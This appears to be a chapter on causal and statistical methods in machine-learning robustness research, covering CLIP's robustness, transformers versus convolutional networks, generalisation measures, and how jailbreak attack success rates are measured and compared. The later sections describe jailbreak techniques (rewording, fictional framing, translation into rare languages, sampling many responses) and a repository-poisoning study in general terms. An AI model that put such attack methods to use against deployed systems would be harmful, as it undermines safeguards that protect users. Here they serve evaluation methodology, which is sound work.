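Testing the role of language required images with both captions and class labels, but ImageNet had only labels. Many of its pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text includes the class name for 94% of them.

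They then trained two models with the same image network, one to match these images with their captions and the other to predict the labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, far below that of OpenAI's models.

This comparison changes both the text and the training objective. A third model separates their effects by using the contrastive objective with captions made of a fixed phrase, such as "a photo of a", followed by the class name. Accuracy on ImageNet was 48.7% with labels, 50.5% with fixed phrases and 31.5% with real captions. Changing the objective therefore made little difference to accuracy, while using the photographers' text lowered it by 19 points. Neither change improved effective robustness.

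Adding language to ImageNet did not make models robust, but language might still help when the images are more varied. To test this, the researchers removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. The test did not remove language completely, because captions still supplied the labels.

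Together, the two experiments resemble a factorial design with two datasets and two amounts of language. Effective robustness depended on the dataset whether or not the model learned from full captions.

The researchers had to rule out a misleading kind of improvement from the test prompts. A classifier that guesses at random is equally accurate on ordinary and shifted images, so mixing random guesses into a good model's answers narrows the gap between its two accuracies while lowering both. The prompts that raised CLIP's effective robustness did so no more than mixing in random guesses would.

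The caption experiment has two weaknesses. Real captions lowered ordinary accuracy, so the finding of no difference relies on effective robustness, which adjusts for that drop even though the training method caused it. The caption model also recognised only 2.7% of the test sketches, so any advantage would be hard to detect.

Feuer and colleagues repeated the comparison with more accurate models, which had to distinguish only 100 classes. Captions gave no advantage at any dataset size, and labels worked better with about 480,000 images or more. Their best ResNet-50 trained on labels used 2.4 million images and was about as robust as CLIP's ResNet-50, which used 400 million. They had collected their images specifically for those 100 classes, which makes this result less surprising.

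They also found that the benefit of captions depends on the label set. Among existing models, those trained on captions had an advantage on 100 broad classes, but with training sets below 400 million images they had no reliable advantage on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on 100 dog breeds. Captions may distinguish a dog from a payphone, but they rarely distinguish between breeds of terrier. A model trained on 10 million captions that contained no ImageNet class names scored 33% on the broad classes and 3% on the breeds. An experiment with a single label set would not reveal this interaction.

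### Which property of the training data matters

"Training distribution" itself combines several factors. The datasets that make CLIP robust are more varied than ImageNet, but they may also contain pictures that resemble the test images. A CLIP model trained on a version of the web dataset LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. This is only an association, since sketches with many counterparts may also show more familiar objects.

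In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data contains images similar to the test images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch, 8.3 million of about 201 million images in total. After retraining, accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images hardly changed. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary images would get only about 14% of the sketches right, so removing the most similar images eliminated only about 15% of CLIP's advantage over such a classifier on sketches.

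The researchers concluded that similarity to the test images was not the main cause. But their method removed only close matches to particular test images, so the training data could still contain other sketches from which a model could learn. For example, a sketch of a cat could help it recognise a sketch of a dog.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how many renditions remained after the earlier study's pruning. Renditions include sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to distinguish renditions from natural images. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the original dataset and at least 6.4% after the most extensive pruning, so the intervention had barely changed their share, the factor that now seemed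 most important.

A stronger intervention was to assemble training sets of 57 million images each and train the same CLIP model on every set. The table shows average accuracy on test sets after images of the wrong kind were removed.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
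| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The first two rows are the better match, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text. Even these two rows may differ in more than style, since people may draw different subjects than they photograph.

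The effect of renditions also depends on the other training images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A regression would need an interaction term between the number of natural images and the number of renditions to describe this.

These experiments narrow the original conclusion by showing that much of CLIP's robustness to sketches and paintings came from seeing such images in training. That exposure does not explain its robustness to other shifts. On new photographs and unusual camera angles, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION with renditions included, so some other property of the web data must be responsible for robustness to those shifts.

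The result also changes how to read Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison of four existing CLIP models. The models had different training sets, but their ASRs on artistic renditions were all between 6.3% and 9.5%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that robustness to artistic styles is therefore largely independent of the training data. But all four training sets came from the web and probably included many renditions. A factor that hardly varies between models may have a large effect on all of them, even though it cannot explain the differences between them.

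### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Some of them compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million, and the two architectures usually had different training recipes. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) instead compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. Both models reached about 77% accuracy on ImageNet.

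With standard training, a strong attack reduced the accuracy of both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 to zero, so the researchers turned to adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy against an attack that adjusts each image in 100 small steps. DeiT-S uses GELU and a standard ResNet-50 uses ReLU as its activation function, the simple formula that a network applies between its layers.

| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
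|---|---|---|
| Own recipes, ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | 40.3% |
| Own recipes, ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| ResNet recipe for both, ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | 31.9% |

Replacing the activation function alone closed the gap of eight points. The abstract attributes this to convolutional networks adopting the transformers' "training recipes", but the researchers could not transfer the rest of the recipe. The transformer's optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and the transformer's data augmentation made it unstable. Even the transformer, DeiT-S, had a robust accuracy of only about 4% against a weaker attack until the researchers introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised it to about 44%.

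In a second test, the attacker covered up to 10% of the image with textured patches. DeiT-S correctly classified 47.7% of the attacked images and the ResNet-50 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with three kinds of augmentation: RandAugment, which applies random distortions; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with every combination of the three, a full factorial experiment.

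| | Neither of the others | RandAugment | MixUp | RandAugment and MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CutMix | 19.7% | 24.3% | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| With CutMix | 49.1% | 52.4% | 39.8% | 48.6% |

With all three augmentations, the ResNet-50 slightly outperformed DeiT-S. Most of the improvement came from CutMix, whose equally weighted main effect is about 21 points. MixUp's main effect is only 1.5 points because it averages two opposite effects from an interaction with CutMix. MixUp raised accuracy by about 10 points without CutMix and lowered it by 6 to 7 points with CutMix. Someone who had tested each augmentation separately would have recommended MixUp.

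The results for distribution shift were different. ImageNet-C contains images with added noise, blur and similar damage. Its figures are relative error scores, so lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of objects but keeps their shapes.

| Model and recipe | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
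| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

DeiT-S remained ahead in every comparison, and the researchers conclude that its architecture is the key and that training has only subtle effects. The claim about training is too strong, because the best training recipe closed about a third of the original gap on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests. ImageNet-A is also an unfair test for this comparison, since it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

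Other experiments support a role for architecture. A ResNet-50 that learned to imitate DeiT-S reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that learned to imitate a ResNet-50 reached 10.9%. A hybrid that fed the output of a small convolutional network into a small transformer did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on two of the tests and worse than DeiT-S. None of these experiments shows which part of the transformer is responsible.

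### Whether one recipe is a fair comparison

Giving both architectures the same recipe seems fair, but the answer then depends on the recipe. In the adversarial training experiment, DeiT-S was level with the ResNet-50 with GELU when each had its own recipe and about eight points behind when both had the ResNet's. Let $Y(a,r)$ be the robustness of architecture $a$ under recipe $r$, with T for the transformer and C for the convolutional network. There are two different estimands:

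$$\Delta(r) = Y(T,r) - Y(C,r)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{best}} = \max_r Y(T,r) - \max_r Y(C,r)$$

The first is the effect of changing only the architecture. It is relevant to a developer who cannot change the recipe, and it varies with the recipe $r$ if architecture and recipe interact. The second is the combined effect of architecture and tuning. It is relevant to a developer who can tune the recipe after choosing an architecture, but it is only meaningful if both architectures get a similar recipe search. The researchers should also choose the recipes on different data from those used for the final comparison.

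Bai and colleagues estimated something between the two. They chose the ResNet's best training recipe by its results on the same shifted test sets, which biases the comparison in the ResNet's favor. But DeiT-S started from a recipe that other researchers had already tuned for it.

Matching models on accuracy creates another problem. After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scored 8.8%. Bai and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because DeiT-S was now also more accurate on ordinary images. When they compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-101 of about the same ordinary accuracy, the gap shrank from 10.4 points to 1.6. However, the ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S, and ordinary accuracy is a post-treatment variable here because the choice of architecture affects it.

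Later experiments do not show a general advantage for transformers. Feuer and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 50.5% accuracy over four shifted test sets, while a small transformer trained on the same data averaged 47.4%. With pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 53.8% and 54.3%. On their smallest dataset, the basic transformer scored 26% and the ResNet-50 scored 42%, but two other transformers, DeiT-S and the newer GC-ViT, reached 29.2% and 39.5%. The choice among transformers therefore mattered almost as much as the choice between the basic transformer and the ResNet.

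Feuer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that architecture, model size and image resolution can all strongly affect robustness. One of their examples compares VOLO, a recent model, with VGG-16, a much older convolutional network. VOLO classified 55% of sketches correctly and VGG-16 only 25%. Both were trained only on ImageNet, but they may differ in training recipe and size as well as architecture.

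*CLIMP* (2026) compares transformers with Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence by updating a compact internal state. In CLIP-style training, a Mamba model averaged 35.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, two points more than the best transformer baseline. On one of the five, the Mamba models also beat an older CLIP transformer trained on 167 times as much data, which the paper calls direct evidence that architecture can outweigh data scale. But that comparison is observational, because the older model differed in both training data and architecture. The two-point difference better indicates the effect of architecture.

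### Measures that are supposed to explain generalisation

In the first two cases, researchers could change the suspected cause directly. This is much harder when the suspected cause is a property that emerges during training. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of such properties that should be larger when the generalisation gap is larger. This gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Some of the measures are based on the size of the network's weights, and others on its sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights increase the training error.

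Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 generalization measures. They chose three levels for each of seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), including depth, learning rate and dropout, and trained image classifiers with all 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each model at the same training loss, because differences in loss could otherwise predict the generalization gap by themselves.

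Their first statistic was Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of models that a measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. This can be misleadingly high, since a measure that reflected only the depth of the network, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation within groups of models that differed in a single hyperparameter, then averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. On this second statistic, the depth measure would score only 0.11. The best sharpness measure scored 0.52, while a measure based on a well-known theoretical bound scored −0.43, which means it tended to rank models in the wrong order.

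Comparing models that differ in one hyperparameter still does not isolate the effect of the measure. Either of these diagrams could produce a high correlation:

```
hyperparameter --> measure --> generalisation gap

hyperparameter --> measure
       |
       +---------> generalisation gap
```

In the second diagram, the hyperparameter confounds the relationship between the measure and the gap. The researchers assigned the hyperparameter, so its effects are causal. The measure is a result of training, so its coefficient in a regression would be observational even if the researchers had set every hyperparameter at random.

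Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, but in these experiments it also came with larger weight norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. Someone who varied only dropout could be misled into concluding that larger weights help a network generalise.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) uses a linear classifier to explain the difference between predicting error and causing it. The classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of two classes according to the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Under certain conditions, theory gives an upper bound on the error that grows with the norm of $w$. But doubling every weight after training doubles the norm without changing the error, because $2w \cdot x$ has the same sign as $w \cdot x$ and every decision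 stays the same. The norm can still predict the error because training has to produce larger weights when the classes are hard to separate.

Researchers could instead add a penalty on the measure during training. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may make training harder in other ways, or may change little because ordinary training already keeps the measure low. A failure to improve generalisation would therefore not show that the measure is irrelevant.

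### Averages, worst cases and shifted data

Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to averaging. If a measure really explained generalisation, they argue, it should predict the effect of every change in the settings under study, not only most of them. They trained pairs of networks that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each member of the pair. For each of 24 measures, they calculated the sign-error:

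$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[\,1 - \mathrm{sgn}(G' - G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C' - C)\,\big]$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are the generalisation gaps of the two networks, and $C$ and $C'$ are their values of the measure. Apart from ties, the sign-error is the share of comparisons in which the measure predicts the wrong direction, so a coin flip would score 0.5.

Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it was always wrong, though some did well in most comparisons. Nearly all the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but most failed to predict the effect of changing depth.

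Many pairs could not be used to test the measures because the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise. After the researchers excluded these pairs, only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of network width remained. Jiang and colleagues had not excluded such pairs, which is one reason the two studies' averages are not directly comparable.

The worst case is a demanding standard, and a measure that fails it may still have a causal role. Suppose that sharpness increases the gap, but greater depth reduces it in some other way. A deeper network could then be sharper and still generalise better, so sharpness would predict the wrong direction even though it was one of several causes. The finding does rule out each of the 24 measures as a complete explanation of these results.

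Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the question to shifted data. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of its images. Measures that predicted the gap on clean images did not reliably predict it on altered ones. How useful a measure was also depended on the architecture. Measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap on corrupted images for one network type, but below 0.1 for the other two.

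The measures' success also depended on which hyperparameter differed. For one architecture, many measures were no better than chance at ranking networks with different learning rates, but more of them worked when the networks differed in weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one network from a group. On a scale from 0 for the best available choice to 1 for the worst, choosing by a sharpness measure scored 0.13, choosing by accuracy on clean validation images scored 0.18, and choosing at random scored 0.39. The intervals for the first two overlap widely. The goal was a small difference between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images, so a network that does badly on both can still score well. The researchers present their results as evidence that the measures are useful for prediction, not as evidence of causal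 mechanisms.

### From association to intervention

The experiments on renditions left open why CLIP is robust to shifts between natural photographs. One hypothesis is that more varied training photographs make models more robust. Researchers could test it in six steps.

1. Name the estimand. It could be the average change in accuracy on shifted photographs when a developer trains the same network on 15 million images from many photographers instead of 15 million from a few. Changes in effective robustness would be a different estimand, because variety may also affect ordinary accuracy.

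2. List the differences between existing varied and uniform datasets. They may include the number of images, the subjects, the quality of the captions, the share of duplicates and the overlap with the test images. Each is a rival explanation.

3. Choose an intervention that changes variety as directly as possible. The researchers could draw both training sets from one large pool, with the same number of images from each class and the same mix of caption lengths. Simply adding a second source of data would change several items on the list at once.

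4. Check that the intervention moved its target and nothing else on the list. Before training, they could measure how similar the images in each set are to one another, how many are renditions and how closely they resemble the test images. If the two sets turn out to be almost equally varied, a null result would say little about the hypothesis.

5. Cross the intervention with a second factor. Training with captions and with class labels on both sets gives four combinations and shows whether variety helps only when the model learns from language. Each combination needs several training runs with different seeds. If the best learning rate differs between combinations, the researchers also have to decide whether to fix it or tune it separately for each one.

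6. Repeat the experiment elsewhere, with another pool of images, another architecture and other shifted test sets. Several independently drawn pairs of training sets are more informative than many seeds on one pair. For a claim about variety in general, the experimental unit is the training set, and any single pair may differ by chance in something that nobody listed.

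## Whether attack success means the same thing in every condition

A regression coefficient describes differences in measured outcomes, so it also picks up any difference in how the researchers measured those outcomes across conditions. If the coefficient for a prompt style is eight percentage points, the style may have made eight more attacks in a hundred succeed. Or it may have had no effect on the attacks and only changed how often the researchers mistook a failure for a success. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because an assigned factor can affect the measurement as well as the outcome.

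### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. They say a comparison of ASRs is meaningful when two conditions hold. First, the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Second, the observed rates must be valid measurements of those probabilities.

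Both attack success rates should be measured against the same goal, with attempts counted in the same way and prompts drawn from the same population. The judge, which decides whether a response counts as a success, should also be valid. It can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model.

Benchmarks can include prompts that a model could answer without violating a policy. One widely cited benchmark has 160 requests that are supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high ASR on these requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe. A coefficient for topic would also be hard to interpret, because nobody has matched the requests across topics for difficulty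 or harm.

### Counting over repeated attempts

An attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, not the share of individual attempts, so it depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used a scoring model to select the one most likely to count as a success. They generated only one response per request with the established method.

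If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ = 1%, this is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. A difference in $k$ can therefore look like the effect of a factor. Suppose two attacks both succeed in 5% of attempts, but the researchers allow one attempt for the first and ten for the second. The attack success rates (ASRs) are then 5% and about 40%, and a regression gives the second attack a coefficient of about 35 points. Adding the number of attempts to the regression can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the extra attempts, because the first attack always gets one attempt and the second always gets ten. If an attack stops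 at its first success, the number of attempts it used is also a post-treatment variable, so any adjustment should use the number allowed.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the number of attempts affected which of two attacks had the higher ASR on one model. An attack that rewords requests had an ASR 32 points higher than an attack that uses fictional scenarios when the first had up to 25 responses per request and the second had one. When both had at most five, the rewording attack's ASR was 50 points lower. The researchers had also reduced the rewording attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

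The formula does not apply to attacks that adapt to earlier responses, because their attempts are not independent. It also does not apply to an average over requests with different values of $p$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* with data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially, as the formula implies. For most models, however, the average success rate approached 100% much more slowly, because a few prompts had very small values of $p$.

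Even when every condition allows the same number of attempts $k$, the direction of the estimated effect can depend on $k$. Suppose that every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt in condition A, while in condition B one request in ten has a 30% chance and the others have none. With one attempt, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1% in A and 3% in B. With 90 attempts, it is 60% in A and 10% in B, so the coefficient for condition changes sign.

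Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they varied how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate of single responses stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. They also sent the 160 unaltered benchmark requests to a model 50 times each at a very random setting and got an ASR of 83%. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different judges. Still, comparing the attack with a single attempt at each unaltered request would make it look far more effective than it is.

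### Errors by the judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true successes that it counts as successes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it counts as failures. The expected observed rate is

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in two conditions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

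$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true difference}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the factor is 0.75. True rates of 20% and 40% become observed rates of 30% and 45%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 15.

Measurement error that differs between conditions can produce an apparent effect when the true attack success rates are equal. Suppose the true rate is 20% in both conditions and the sensitivity is 0.90, but the specificity is 0.95 in one condition and 0.85 in the other. The observed rates are then 22% and 30%, a false difference of 8 points. Collecting more data makes this difference look more certain. With 1,000 independent responses per condition, its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 12 points.

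In logistic regression, misclassifying attack success can create an interaction even when the error rates are the same in every condition. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of success by four on two models, whose true success rates without it are 1% and 20%. If success is measured with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 on both models, the observed odds ratios are about 1.2 and 2.6. The first model seems much less affected because most of its observed successes are false positives.

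Even a judge that is equally accurate in both conditions can produce different attack success rates (ASRs) when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first system, compared with 0.76 and 0.84 on the second.

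Changing the judge can affect some attacks' scores much more than others'. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translate requests into less common languages had an average ASR of 96.0% under a rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Under a language-model judge that also assesses how specific and convincing an answer is, their ASR was 2.7%. They ranked first of eight attacks under the rule and last under the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which involves no refusal but does not help an attacker.

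Judge error may also vary with the model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, another judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. These figures do not measure the judge's general accuracy, because the sample excluded every response the first judge had passed as safe.

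The same concern applies to factors such as model size. In the fine-tuning study by Bowen and colleagues, a language model rated how harmful the answers were. If this rater detected harm more easily in the fluent answers of larger models, the coefficient for size would include that difference in detection.

False positives inflate the ASR more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its responses, independently of one another. The ASR is 5% with one attempt per request and 92% with 50. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported ASR relied on drawing many responses, and it had the lowest ASR after a correction for false positives.

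### Rates with different denominators

Studies that exclude images a classifier misclassifies before the attack from its attack success rate (ASR) may score each model on different images, even if all the models start from the same list. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) does this with 18 models and a common set of 1,000 images, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) acknowledges the problem. Comparisons of several attacks on one model avoid it because every attack is scored on the same images.

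In this invented example, two models see the same 1,000 images.

| | Correct before attack | Still correct after attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 540 | 10% |
| Model B | 900 | 640 | 29% |

Both models initially classify the same 600 easy images correctly, and the attack causes errors on the same 60 of them. Model B also classifies 300 harder images correctly, and the attack causes errors on 200 of those. Model B's ASR is therefore 29%, almost three times model A's 10%, although under attack it correctly classifies every image that model A does and another 100. *Back in Black* (2021) formally analyzes why comparing such rates directly is a fallacy.

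If the factor is a training method, it affects which images the model classifies correctly, so selecting those images conditions on a post-treatment variable. Researchers can avoid this by reporting ordinary and robust accuracy over all images. They can also calculate the ASR on the images that both models classify correctly, which gives 10% for each model here. That comparison is fair, but it covers only the easier images, and the set may shrink with each added model. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting ordinary accuracy and comparing success example by example, not just on average.

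Some studies lack the original version of each altered image and can't tell which images a model would have classified correctly. In their comparison of 36 vision models, Zimmerli and colleagues handled such cases with an approximation:

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \frac{\text{accuracy on similar unaltered images} - \text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on similar unaltered images}}$$

They checked the estimate on 19 attacks for which they had both versions. It underestimated the ASR by an average of 3.09 percentage points over the 684 combinations of model and attack, with a standard deviation of 1.93. This happens because an alteration sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets part of the loss in accuracy. Fixed noise or masks can have this effect, but an attacker who searches for the worst alteration and may leave the image unchanged would never cause it.

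The underestimate may not cancel out when models are compared, because less accurate models have more wrong answers that can become right. If a tenth of those answers became right, the ASR would be about 1 point too low for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy and 10 points too low for one with 50%. Since larger models tend to be more accurate, the approximation could make the benefit of size look smaller than it is. Zimmerli and colleagues report that the approximation ranks the models consistently, but the slope could be wrong even if the ranking is correct.

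### Measuring and correcting the error

Researchers can prevent some of these problems by fixing the test items, the definition of success and the number of attempts before the experiment. If they also save every response, others can recalculate the results with a different judge or number of attempts.

To measure judge error, people need to label a random sample of responses from every condition, preferably without knowing which condition each came from. Researchers can then report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each condition. Labelling only the responses the judge flagged would reveal its false positives but not the successes it missed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 labels per condition, on responses not used to tune the judge.

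Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the formula for judge error to estimate the true rate:

$$t = \frac{r - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1}$$

Here $t$ is the estimated true rate, $r$ the observed rate, $s$ the estimated sensitivity and $c$ the estimated specificity. In the example with observed rates of 22% and 30%, the formula returns 20% for both conditions. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too, so the variance has three parts:

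$$\frac{1}{(s + c - 1)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + t^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of judged responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of true failures and true successes among the human labels. With 1,000 judged responses per condition and 100 labels of each kind, the interval for the corrected difference runs from about −10 to 10 points. It is more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one, mostly because of the limited number of human labels.

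Model scores can need the correction even when they agree well with human scores overall. Arawjo averaged six language models' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. Agreement with human raters was "substantial" by a common standard (a weighted kappa of 0.66), but the uncorrected model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), while the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The model scores were somewhat too high on one topic and slightly too low on another. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

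Arawjo used prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method takes the judge's average score over all responses and adds the average of human score minus judge score in the labelled sample. Doing this separately for each condition removes a bias that affects only some conditions.

Applying an estimate of judge error from one condition to all conditions can be worse than making no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores placed it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one estimate of judge error for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. For the first model, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small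 number greatly magnifies any error.

Applying Lee and colleagues' formula with separate estimates for each model gave an interval from −64 to 53 points. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, did not contain the true difference. Fiedler therefore advises researchers to check the judge's quality for each model first and to weaken their claims when that quality is poor.

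## Reporting effect sizes and uncertainty

Two papers can analyse the same outcomes and give readers very different impressions. One might report that a prompt doubled the odds of a successful attack, and the other that it raised the success rate by one percentage point. Their margins of error can also differ several-fold if they count different things as independent observations.

### Odds ratios and percentage points

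Järviniemi and colleagues, who study rare behaviour, argue for odds ratios. They point out that rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, although the first is a far bigger relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. Rises from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all have about the same odds ratio, because each roughly doubles the odds.

This suits their aim of finding out what a model responds to. They had also rewritten their scenarios until the models misbehaved, so the absolute rates partly reflect how much they rewrote.

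Percentage points are more useful than odds ratios for anyone dealing with the consequences, because harm scales with the number of successful attacks. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both have an odds ratio of about 2, but in 10,000 sessions the first means 100 more successful attacks and the second means 1,700 more.

A difference in percentage points is hard to apply to a different starting rate, since a rate of 5% cannot fall by eight points. An odds ratio always gives a rate between 0% and 100%. In the repository-poisoning experiment by Zhu and colleagues, terse prompts had an odds ratio of 0.71. This ratio lowers the 45.5% success rate for running tests to 37.2%, a drop of 8.3 points, and the 8.6% rate for fixing bugs to 6.3%, a drop of 2.3 points. A rate calculated this way can still be wrong, because the true odds ratio may differ between the two tasks.

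Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. Järviniemi and colleagues loosely describe an odds ratio of 2 as a doubling of the rate, which is accurate only for rare events. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 2% to 3.9%, but it raises 21%, the overall rate in their data, to about 35%, and 50% to 67%. The simplest way to prevent this mistake is to report the rate in every condition next to the odds ratio, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

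### Interactions that exist on only one scale

The terse-prompt example assumes the same odds ratio for both tasks, so there is no interaction on the odds-ratio scale. There is an interaction in percentage points, because the drop is 8.3 points for one task and 2.3 for the other. The reverse happens if an attack raises the success rate from 1% to 5% on one model and from 50% to 54% on another. Both increases are 4 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points, but the first model's odds ratio is more than four times the second's.

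Percentage points and odds ratios can rank effects differently. Suppose a prompt raises the success rate from 10% to 20% on model A and from 40% to 55% on model B. The effect is larger for model B in percentage points (15 versus 10) but larger for model A in odds ratios (2.25 versus 1.83). Researchers could therefore describe either model as more sensitive to the prompt, depending on which scale they use.

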